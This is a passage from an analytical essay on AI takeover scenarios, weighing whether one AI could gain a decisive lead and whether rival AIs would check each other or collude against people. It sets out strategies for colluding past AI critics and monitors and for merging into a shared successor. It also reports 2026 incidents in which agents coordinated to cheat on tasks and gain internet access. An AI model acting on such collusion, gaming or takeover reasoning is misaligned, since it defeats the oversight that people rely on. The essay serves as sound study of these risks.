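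Christiano applied the idea to Bostrom's chapter in a comment on Grace's post. Commenters were discussing an estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He noted that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. One of today's largest projects, spending $100 billion, would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same total of $10 trillion, though its competitors may have budgets of the same size.

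Another commenter objected that an AI could steal what it had not produced. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war. If one company came to dominate the economy, he thought others were much more likely to seize its assets than it was to get away with seizing theirs. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he would have been surprised if the world were still that unprepared once human-level AI looked close.

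Christiano did describe one way in which a small project could win. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity on Earth, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% of them. If people saw this coming, the rest of the world would have time to invest too. He therefore agreed with Bostrom that very fast and surprising progress could produce a decisive advantage. But he did not expect such progress, and without it he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

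### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead in a slow takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that Christiano's picture still allows for a single winner. He adopted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. On that assumption, he estimated at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI will be able to take over the world if it chooses to.

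His evidence came from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. At 10 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of progress take three years, and at 100 times they take less than four months. A lead of a few years or even a few months might therefore be decisive.

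The usual objection is that no project could get so far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all published innovations as well as its own secrets. The project with the most secrets then knows the most, although everyone else together invents more. He saw no reason for leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times as frequent just because research had sped up. He also didn't expect investors to become that much more impatient, so a leading project could "go quiet" and use their money to keep running for about five years.

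Some invented figures illustrate how much a leader must hoard in this model. Suppose the world publishes 90 innovations a year, while the leader makes 10 in secret and the runner-up makes 8. After five years the leader knows 500 and the runner-up 490, a gap the runner-up can close in about five weeks. If progress is 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a decisive lead is three years, and to gain it in that time the leader would have to make about 67 secret innovations a year, roughly two-thirds of what everyone else produces. If progress is 100 times as fast, a decisive lead is 0.3 years, and the leader would need only 14 a year. Hoarding can therefore produce a decisive lead in the second case, but hardly in the first. If the leader has only one year in which to hoard, even the 0.3-year lead takes about 37 secret innovations.

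Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, explains why a leading AI developer might share its work. Renting out its AI may be its most profitable option, and customers could then use the AI to build a rival. Secrecy may also do little good if copying something known to work is easier than searching for something new. He sees a danger if research into intelligence becomes so profitable that the leader has its AI work only on improving itself, because the leader could then afford to get far ahead.

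Kokotajlo's imagined timeline also contains an arithmetic slip. He equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years. The lead meets his 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

A few months after publishing the post, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he called one of its key arguments "importantly flawed" and recommended leaving it out of a review of the year's posts. A lead in calendar time shrinks when everybody speeds up. If a project is a year ahead today and all research becomes ten times as fast, the runner-up covers that year's ground in about five weeks. In both the post and the review, he concluded only that a slow takeoff could give a single project a decisive advantage. But he now saw a strong force working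 against this wherever many projects shared in the takeoff, which is close to the opposite of what he had first argued.

### From a lead to control

A huge lead in AI would not by itself amount to control of the world, just as the United States did not control the world when only it had nuclear weapons. One commenter on Grace's post thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that it would have been hard for any small group inside the United States to gain control that way.

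The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a better precedent for a small attacker. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men of their own, but they also had many local allies, and the diseases they carried killed vast numbers of people. Kokotajlo commented that an AI would find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with one faction taking the AI's advice. On his reading, divisions among people help the attacker, so a world with many powers would not necessarily resist.

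In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale calls an advantage decisive if its holder could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, could keep advancing itself, and would plausibly be willing to do so. This requires less than conquest, but it would still be hard to achieve against a country with nuclear weapons, which can retaliate even after a devastating first strike. The attacker would have to destroy the country's weapons, remove its ability or will to order retaliation, or be able to withstand the retaliation. Intelligence alone may not be enough for any of these, since new weapons take energy, physical experiments and time to develop, and might fail when first used. Pimpale also expects systems like today's language models to need months or years to become strongly superintelligent, which makes it more likely that several projects will take off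 together.

Hoffman asks why strong agents don't already take everything from weak ones. Conquest uses up resources, and a victim's most valuable asset is often their own skill, which the conqueror can't simply take. AIs could weaken both restraints, because a winner can run copies of itself on captured computers. But potential victims could join forces to punish an aggressor, or set up their hardware to become useless if captured. They could also surrender on condition that the winner adopts a mixed goal, like the one Bostrom's paperclip and pencil makers might share, though the result would still be a singleton.

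### The singleton hypothesis

Nine years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave another argument for a single power at the top, one that doesn't depend on AI. His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form such a power, called a singleton, and he thought it "more likely true than not". His main evidence was that political units had grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to international organisations. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton. Better surveillance and lie detection might help one form, while cryptography might hinder some kinds. A catastrophe could also build support for one, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

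The trend is less steady than this suggests. As empires broke up, the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today. Bostrom mentions a lead in AI as one route to a singleton, but his forecast gives no date and doesn't say which route is likely. The forecast is persuasive largely because it covers a long period. Hoffman assumes that a world of several powers can turn into a singleton but that a singleton can never turn back. If the chance of a singleton forming is only 1% a year, one is more likely than not to form within 69 years, but the chance that it forms in the year of an AI takeoff is still 1%.

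Bostrom concludes that a singleton will emerge, but it need not be the lone AI of the takeover stories. A world federation founded two centuries from now would make his hypothesis true, even if no AI had ever acted alone.

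## The view that many AIs and equipped defenders would prevent a takeover

An AI can be ahead of every rival and still be weaker than all of them together. Most people who think a takeover by one AI is unlikely start from this fact, but they rely on different safeguards. Some expect AI to take the form of many limited services, so that no single agent can take over. Others expect powerful agents to keep each other in check, much as the branches of a government do. Some want to give defenders better tools than attackers have, and others expect human organisations to adopt AI slowly and stay in charge of it. A world could have any of these safeguards without the rest. Their supporters also disagree about whether superhuman agents are coming at all.

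### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed studying how people produce AI systems and what they use them for. He thought researchers had modelled superintelligence on an idealised human decision-maker, a single mind acting on one set of goals. Companies develop AI systems to perform tasks, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, which Drexler calls providing services. A translation system might become better than any human translator, and use extensive knowledge of the world, without having any plans for the world.

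AI research also consists of tasks, so services can speed up the development of further services. Drexler accepts that this could lead to an intelligence explosion, but he expects the improvement to happen across a whole industry, while Bostrom's seed AI improves itself in private. The result, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including develop new services on request. Someone might still build a self-improving agent, and this would become easier over time. By then, however, the agent would offer little that the services did not, and the rest of the world could already oppose it with superintelligent-level abilities.

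The services might conspire. Drexler thinks this would be hard, for reasons that the blogger Peter McCluskey quotes in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022). Anyone who wants good answers has a reason to let several different systems propose them, and to have varied critics look for mistakes. Any one critic could expose a deception. Developers can also use fixed copies that remember nothing from one problem to the next, so a system can't return a favour or punish a traitor. Finally, each system needs only the information for its own task, so it may know very little about the general situation.

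Suppose an AI hides a flaw in the design of a power station, and each critic reviewing the design has a 50% chance of keeping quiet. The flaw gets through about once in a thousand attempts if ten critics decide independently, but half the time if the ten are copies that all decide alike. Drexler's argument therefore needs real variety among the systems, which running more copies doesn't provide.

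Since 2019, developers have mostly departed from Drexler's approach by building general-purpose models, giving them memory, and running them as agents on long tasks. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026), writing a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, describe groups of agents at OpenAI that coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. These incidents count against Drexler's forecast more than against his advice, since nobody had kept the agents apart in the ways he recommends. McCluskey had already thought that the precautions were affordable but that a typical software developer wouldn't bother with them unless people were widely worried about collusion. He gave Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of buying enough time to find a more stable solution.

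### AIs that check each other

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technologies, expects AIs to become far more intelligent than people and to pursue many different goals. Its *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, proposes bringing these AIs into the arrangements that already let people with different goals live together. The chapter describes civilisation as a kind of superintelligence that combines the knowledge of billions of people and institutions, increasingly through voluntary exchanges that leave both sides better off by their own standards.

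The chapter's political model is the United States Constitution. The framers did not trust future officials to be good, so they gave each of them limited powers and set institutions against one another. They accepted slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny. Applied to AI, this approach would mean that nobody has to work out how to give a machine exactly the right values. An AI that wants to survive and gather resources is harmless as long as it can do both only by trading with others. If it is also a small player, it profits from everyone else's work and has a reason to support the rules.

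This last condition is essential, as Foresight acknowledges. An AI with 1% of the world's resources faces potential opponents with 99 times as much, while an AI with 40% faces opponents with only one and a half times as much, and only if all of them join in. The chapter warns that the expectation of voluntary dealing can collapse once the rest of the world is not much bigger than one entity. Checks and balances can therefore help to prevent a decisive lead, but they can't be relied on after someone has gained one. They also require defences that a cleverer attacker can't outwit, and the book proposes computer security that doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence.

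Foresight also favors having many AIs because a government that expects a competitor to gain control of the world has a reason to attack first. This is true even if the competitor's AI would be perfectly well-behaved, or if the government is mistaken and no AI capable of giving anyone such control is possible. The danger is avoided if nobody expects a single winner.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has long held a similar view. Foresight quotes him as saying that "many, many AIs" working to stop occasional bad actors are far more likely than one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) discusses a podcast interview from the autumn of 2026 in which Altman again argued against a single superintelligence. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam says that competition between several companies with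 closed models is already much safer than a monopoly, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it safer still. He wants developers to use their AIs to check one another's. The interviewers at Superalignment, who first published the conversation, add that customers can switch between language models at almost no cost, so no company can lock them in as the makers of operating systems did.

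### Better tools for defenders

A balance between AIs offers little protection if one successful attack can destroy everybody. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, therefore emphasises the kind of technology people develop. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that some technologies make the world better much more reliably than others, and that some can reduce the harm that others do. The pursuit of profit won't automatically select these, so people have to choose them. His programme, defensive acceleration, favours technologies that protect more than they threaten. A filter that removes viruses from indoor air is a good example, because it protects against both natural and artificial diseases and would be very hard to turn into a weapon.

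Good defences make attacks less likely to succeed, so fewer are worth attempting. They work even if nobody knows which AI is misaligned, and they also work against human attackers. Buterin has criticised the scenario *AI 2027* for leaving out such defences, because they let the rest of the world resist.

Buterin has since applied the same thinking to AI companies. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he attacks what the blogger Scott Alexander calls "plan C". Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety get as far ahead as they can, pause when their AI is about to become dangerous, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful competitors catch up. Buterin sees little practical difference between this and an open attempt to dominate, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". He judges a plan by what would happen if everyone adopted it, and if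 every company that trusted itself followed plan C, the result would be a race. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he prefers distributed defences, wide access to models, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

### Human control and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a superintelligence to defend against. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call the idea "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, and they expect this work to become a growing part of people's jobs. They offer this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

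Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on how far AI could change the world. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. AI may well find drugs faster, for example, but each drug still needs clinical trials that take years. They don't regard such bottlenecks as permanent, and they would like to make trials faster. They object to the assumption that a superintelligence would remove every bottleneck, which they find among the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics.

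Slow adoption limits an AI that gains influence by selling its services or by running parts of a hospital or an army, but it does much less to limit one that breaks the rules. In the Sable story, the AI did not have to put its plague through a clinical trial, though it still needed laboratories, money and helpers. Kapoor and colleagues do not rely on bottlenecks alone. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that still works when some models are misaligned or in the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

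They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could undermine their forecast. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. A result like this can go out of date within months, so it supports their view of the present much better than their view of the next decade.

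### If one AI in ten is an ally

All of these safeguards could work even if no AI cared about people. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how much it would help if a few did. In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, they imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be "our aligned advocates". They tentatively conclude that humanity is safer with many AIs.

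Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons why having many AIs might protect people. The aligned AIs may form a "critical mass" large enough to protect them. Even if they do not, people might have influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do in international politics. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could die as bystanders in a long war between the AIs. They admit that if such wars were likely enough, taking the one-time risk of a single AI might be safer.

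The size of the critical mass decides whether a large population is a blessing. If each AI's chance is independent, the probabilities of reaching different thresholds are as follows:

| Number of surviving AIs | At least 5% must be aligned | At least a third must be aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 98% | less than one in a billion |

If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, about a tenth of a large population will almost certainly be aligned. Humanity is then almost certainly safe if a tenth is enough to protect it. If protection takes a third, humanity is almost certain to lose, and would have had better odds with a single dominant AI. If the AIs' flaws are perfectly correlated, the chance that humanity is safe stays at 10% however many AIs there are.

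McCluskey considers a more hopeful version, in which every AI roughly shares human values but has its own random errors. With an astronomical number of AIs and equal bargaining power, the errors would cancel out and the AIs would jointly want what people want. He thinks it "wildly optimistic" to expect the errors to be mostly unrelated. This canceling would not happen in the original thought experiment, because nine-tenths of the AIs want something other than what people want.

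A tenth of the AIs may hold much less than a tenth of the power, for instance if they run on a few old computers. If these defenders do hold a tenth, they can protect people against a united majority with the other nine-tenths only if defending takes no more than a ninth as much power as attacking. Against a single attacker of their own size, it's enough if defending takes no more power than attacking. Their chances therefore depend heavily on how far the misaligned AIs cooperate.

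Divisions among the misaligned AIs could also give a small group of aligned AIs great influence. If two hostile blocs each have 45% of the power, the aligned 10% can decide which one wins and ask for people's safety in return. If one bloc has 60%, it doesn't need them. The two equal blocs could also make peace and leave the aligned AIs out, so a minority can't count on this influence for long.

People would also have to know which AIs to trust, since a misaligned AI would have reason to pose as an ally. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes the plans of the researcher known as davidad, which offer a partial solution. He used to hope that the world would agree to use AI safely. He now expects both rogue AIs and large numbers of aligned ones, and he wants to give the aligned ones tools for mathematical proof. The programme he works on aims to produce software and small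 neural networks that come with proofs, so that people can verify them before using them. Such a proof wouldn't show whether the AI that wrote the software is friendly, but people would have less need to know that if they could check, for example, that a new control system for the power grid does only what it should.

### Where the supporters differ

How much the objections matter depends on what kind of AI each supporter expects.

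| Supporter | Main safeguard | View of superhuman agents |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Many limited services, with varied critics | Possible but unnecessary; expects superintelligent services |
| Foresight | AIs that check each other under common rules | Expects them |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Aligned AIs and coalitions | Assume them |
| Buterin | Defensive technology in many hands | Unsure; has at most "medium confidence" in any forecast |
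| Naam | Wide access and competition | Regards runaway AI as an unproven fear |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Human control, slow adoption and resilience | Doubt the usual concept of superintelligence |

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody needs to work out how law could bind a superhuman agent, though human attackers would still be a problem. Foresight, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein can't dismiss that question as easily.

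### Could the allies keep up?

An AI that looks after people has less left to invest in itself. Suppose the misaligned AIs reinvest everything and double their resources each year, while the aligned ones spend a fifth of their gains on people and grow by 80%. Over ten years, the aligned share of all resources falls from 10% to less than 4%. If the aligned AIs spend only a hundredth of their gains on people, their share falls only to about 9.6% over the same period.

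The amount of resources needed to protect people therefore matters a great deal, and it may be small. A rich civilisation of AIs could feed and house everyone with a tiny part of its output. An aligned AI that takes a long view also has reason, like other agents with long-term goals, to gather resources first and spend them later. While people still have money and own the computers, they can favour the AIs they trust, which might more than make up for what those AIs spend on protecting people.

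However, aligned AIs couldn't protect people from every danger by spending their own money on them. McCluskey points out that computers give off heat, and that a large enough population of AIs would warm the Earth enough to severely restrict biological life. To prevent this, aligned AIs would have to limit what all the other AIs do, which would require power over them or a rule that everyone obeys.

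### Would the law protect people?

Human law works partly because no citizen is much stronger than all the others. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) observes that even the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence could change that, and people would then keep their liberties only as long as whoever controlled it allowed them to. Dickens thinks a gradual process might keep power balanced, but he doesn't expect this to happen by itself. He would prefer a pause in AI development.

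Supporters of checks and balances can answer that superhuman agents would enforce the law against one another to keep the peace among themselves, as Hanson expected, so people would not have to enforce it alone. Even a strong AI might favor a rule against taking from the weak, since it will soon be weak compared with newer models. If the AIs made an exception for humans, they would set a precedent that others could later use against them.

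But exceptions can be stable. Humans have strict laws against killing each other, yet they kill animals in enormous numbers. Foresight itself blames the killing of animals on the lack of voluntary arrangements between species. McCluskey points out that cats are good at getting people to feed them but have no say in whether people spay them. He suspects that people benefit from simple universal rules partly because they are bad at agreeing on complicated ones. AIs may be better at agreeing on complicated rules, and could work out ones that protect only AIs. He also notes that the American constitution depends on politicians having only a limited ability to collude.

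Foresight adds that AIs could gain from trading with people even if the AIs were better at everything, because each side can specialise. This is a standard result in economics, but it does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, or that an AI would rather trade for something than take it.

### Who else gets the tools

Giving powerful AI to every defender also gives it to attackers. One reader of Naam's July 2026 essay *Two AI Futures to Choose From* asked him to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Dickens likewise warns that the spread of AI increases the risk of catastrophes from competition.

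Naam replies that every technology has done damage, and that the proposed remedies could lead to totalitarian rule. People who run websites and other systems need access to strong models to secure those systems. In the July essay, he puts the burden of proof on those who want a single, tightly controlled AI. He writes that the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. His family had lived under a dictatorship in Egypt.

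History offers strong evidence of the danger of tyranny but little about technologies that let a small group kill millions, because few people have ever had access to any. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, gives a more recent reason for caution in *AI #197* (2026). He reports that American security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging everyone to replace their encryption quickly after new advances in code-breaking. He argues that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody had planned for, and that some could have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if closed American models had no large lead. Such a lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tools, but it is also the concentration of power that Naam fears.

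The two aims are easier to combine than the argument makes it seem. Several competing companies could each give hospitals, banks and software maintainers early access to their new models. No single company would be in control, and attackers would still have to wait. This fits Naam's view that several closed developers are much better than one, though he would go further and release the weights.

Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That is a reasonable test, but it leaves out models that are dangerous only in the hands of a skilled attacker. The evidence would also have to come before the model's release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

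## The view that rival AIs would side with each other against people

A balance of power among AIs protects people only while the AIs oppose each other. Some writers think AIs with different goals would instead make a deal that excludes humanity, which would make twenty AIs about as dangerous as one.

Yudkowsky had said something like this to Hanson in 2008. He returned to it in 2022, in points 34 and 35 of a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He expects them to cooperate with each other but not with people, because cooperating requires reasoning reliably about how a superintelligence's code will behave, which people can't do.

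Point 35 applies this to plans for making AIs police each other. An AI that secretly wants staples designs a machine, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips has to check the design. The designer could make a binding promise to give half the universe to any checker that approves its work. If the checker can verify that promise, it has a reason to approve, even though it doesn't care about staples. Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

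The AIs would gain little by leaving people out. Twenty AIs that divide everything equally get 5% each, and with humanity as a twenty-first equal partner they would get about 4.8%. If people asked for only a thousandth of everything, each AI would still get 4.995%. A staple maximiser would prefer the full 5% if it could exclude people without risk. But if fighting people carried even a 1% risk of losing everything, each AI would lose ten times as much on average by fighting as by giving people their thousandth. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore requires that people are too weak to be worth including, or that the AIs can't trust them to keep a bargain.

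### Adding up the AIs

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion in 2022 without assuming superintelligence. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, starts from an estimate that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year, or 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers.

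Karnofsky considers whether such AIs would balance each other if many companies and governments had them. He answers that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, provided that the AIs have different goals from people and are "willing to coordinate with each other". He grants this condition for the sake of argument, and in a footnote he says only that AIs would have many ways to coordinate, such as email. But being able to email each other gives neither AI a reason to believe that the other will do its part.

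AIs' combined resources are a poor guide to the outcome if the AIs don't all side with each other. Suppose AIs control 60% of all resources and people control 40%. United AIs outweigh people by three to two, but if AIs holding a third of that 60% side with people, the ratio reverses. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* also objects that Karnofsky's story leaves out the fierce competition between countries over chips, raw materials and AI secrets. A government that fears a rival's AI has good reason to look for signs that its own AI and the rival's are working together.

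### The conspirators' dilemma

Two AIs that plot together face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about trust. Each can keep quiet about the plot or report it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model collusion this way, with these payoffs to the first AI:

| | The other keeps quiet | The other reports |
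|---|---|---|
| First AI keeps quiet | 2 | −1 |
| First AI reports | 3 | 0 |

Each AI gets 1 more by reporting than by staying silent, whatever the other does. If both report, both get 0, although they would have gotten 2 each by staying silent. Anyone who expects AIs to unite has to explain why both would stay silent despite this incentive.

### AIs that think alike

Two identical programs in identical situations make the same choice, so either both get 2 or both get 0. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that this closely resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to act when someone has already predicted your choice. Philosophers disagree about the answer. Some hold that an AI should keep quiet, since its copy will then have kept quiet too. Others reply that neither choice causes the other, so the AI still gains 1 by reporting.

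Philosophers have written much less about agents that are merely alike. Suppose an AI treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and thinks they will choose the same way with probability *q*. Keeping quiet is worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*) and reporting is worth 3(1 − *q*), so keeping quiet is better if *q* is above two-thirds.

The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis gives a reason why superintelligences might side with each other against people. There are far fewer ways to reason well than to reason badly, so AIs would think more alike as they improved. Each could predict the others by consulting its own reasoning, and they could conspire without discussing it. People would be excluded because they don't think in the same way.

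AIs that reason equally well may still act differently. Two perfect chess players make different moves because one has white and the other black. An AI that expects to grow stronger may want to keep a plot secret, while one that is about to be replaced may want to reveal it to people in exchange for something. AIs that think alike might also both insist on 60% of the winnings, which they can't both have.

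The argument is strongest for copies of one model, which hardly count as rivals. Duclaux and colleagues mention that during the OpenAI incidents of summer 2026, some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for each agent on its own. Those agents worked for the same developer, so their behaviour is weak evidence about AIs from competing companies. Only experiments on real models can show how alike AIs from different companies are.

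### Reading each other's code

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other before acting. One such program keeps quiet if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise reports. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program reports, and the player who switched gets 0 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium, and the players can rely on each other without friendship, a shared history or a court.

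*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies of this program would betray each other if somebody added a meaningless comment to the code of one. A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will keep quiet, and reports the other if it finds none. When two such programs meet, each can keep quiet only if it proves that the other will. Despite this apparent circularity, a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both will find the proof if they search long enough.

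A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that occasionally cooperates without checking, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If each program cooperates without checking 5% of the time, two of them reach an answer after 20 steps on average. With three players, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so the tenth layer alone contains about 600. Yudkowsky's twenty AIs would need a method that requires fewer simulations.

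Real AIs would probably have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues let eight simple programs play the dilemma and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. In one series, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure its partner was suitable. When the programs' information removed 47% of their uncertainty about who they faced, betrayal was the only stable result. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under complete transparency. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that reading each other's code makes no difference if both players can secretly change what their programs do.

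This last result matters for today's AIs, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. Each AI would also have to know that the code it was shown is the code its partner runs. If AIs get good enough tools for reading each other's code, people might use the same tools to check an AI's promises. But nobody can read a person's code, so the AI would need some other reason to trust people.

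### A successor built by both

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. Trade involves haggling and enforcing contracts, and a merger avoids some of this but creates managers who may serve themselves. Dai (2008) suggested in *trade or merge?* that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because two AIs could create a third that works for both. They could build it where both can observe the process, transfer their resources to it in stages and then shut themselves down. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a deal of this kind between American and Chinese AIs.

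The usual proposal is that the successor maximises a weighted sum of its makers' goals, *w*A + (1 − *w*)B. This doesn't always produce a compromise. If Bostrom's paperclip maker and pencil maker each value their millionth item as much as their first, and *w* is 0.51, the successor makes only paperclips, because any lump of matter scores more as paperclips than as pencils.

Maximizing the weighted sum of the two AIs' satisfaction gives both of them something only if each extra item matters less than the last. If each AI's satisfaction grows with the square root of its output, equal weights give an equal split, and giving the paperclip maker a weight of 0.6 gives it about 69% of the matter. Without diminishing returns, the two could toss a coin for everything, which each would value as much as a guaranteed half, but the loser would then have to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that this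 is why wars over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

People could hardly join such a merger. As Ruthenis notes, they don't know how to specify their own values or check that a successor has them, and if they did, they could have built an aligned AI.

Dai drew two more conclusions in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on those laws to protect them too, as Hanson had hoped they would. And an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging brings power, the AIs that people can control would end up with less of it than the others.

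These conclusions assume that AIs have goals they can write down and add together. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* questions this assumption, and if the paper is right, merging goals would be no easier for AIs than for people. Each AI would also have to give a new system exactly the intended goals, which its own developer failed to do. In the Sable story, the AI puts off improving itself for years because it can't yet do this. An early AI that merged with a rival might create a successor that shares neither AI's goals.

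### Who gets to negotiate

Ruthenis thinks that AIs would probably use such methods, but that his conclusion doesn't depend on them. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit the same population, and colonial powers that had long fought each other still cooperated to subjugate other peoples. He thinks this happens because powerful parties talk to each other more often than to the weak, and understand each other better.

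He asks the reader to imagine belonging to a pre-industrial tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want. The nations hate each other much more than they dislike the tribe. The tribe knows where the natural resources are, so it offers to help one nation trick the other in return for protection. The nation considers this sensible offer, but its diplomats meet the other side many times before they next meet the tribe. They hint at the tribe's offer in order to win small points in other disputes, until everyone knows the plan. The second nation then makes a counter-offer that the tribe couldn't have matched even if it had been in the room.

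AIs negotiating without people could shrink people's share quickly, because they might get through a thousand rounds of talks before a person had read the first message. If each round cut that share by 1%, people would keep 37% of it after a hundred rounds and about 0.004% after a thousand.

The colonial record partly supports Ruthenis. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European rivals agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. But Ethiopia bought modern weapons from competing European powers and defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. Siam, between British and French colonies, gave up territory but kept its independence. Both countries could make conquest difficult, and each was useful to one European power as a barrier against another. Being left out of the talks was most dangerous for peoples who could neither resist nor offer the Europeans anything.

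Talking quickly also doesn't make a promise binding. In Ruthenis's example, the two nations have armies, trade and a reputation to lose, so each can punish the other for cheating. Two AIs running on other people's servers may have no way to do that.

### Why AIs might make peace with each other and not with people

The two obstacles to peace in Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), hidden strength and promises that nobody can enforce, could also arise between people and AIs. Goldstein's bargaining model shows how hidden strength can lead to war. If a war would destroy 20% of what is in dispute, and each side has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 40% of the total to each. Any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 56% from war, and no division can give both that much.

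Such misjudgements are especially likely between people and AIs, in Goldstein's view, because the two have never fought and many people may not accept that software is something to bargain with. Some concessions would also weaken whoever made them in every later dispute, such as an AI accepting an off switch or people letting an AI improve itself. Once fighting starts, it may be hard to limit. Human enemies have stopped at coastlines or refrained from using nuclear weapons because both sides recognised these as natural limits, but an AI may have no territory, cities or civilians for such limits to protect.

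AIs could have many of the same difficulties with each other as with people. The online textbook AI Safety Book lists the same factors, such as shifts in power, for conflicts among AIs and for conflicts between AIs and people. Anyone who claims that AIs would unite against people needs to explain why they would overcome these difficulties better with each other than with people.

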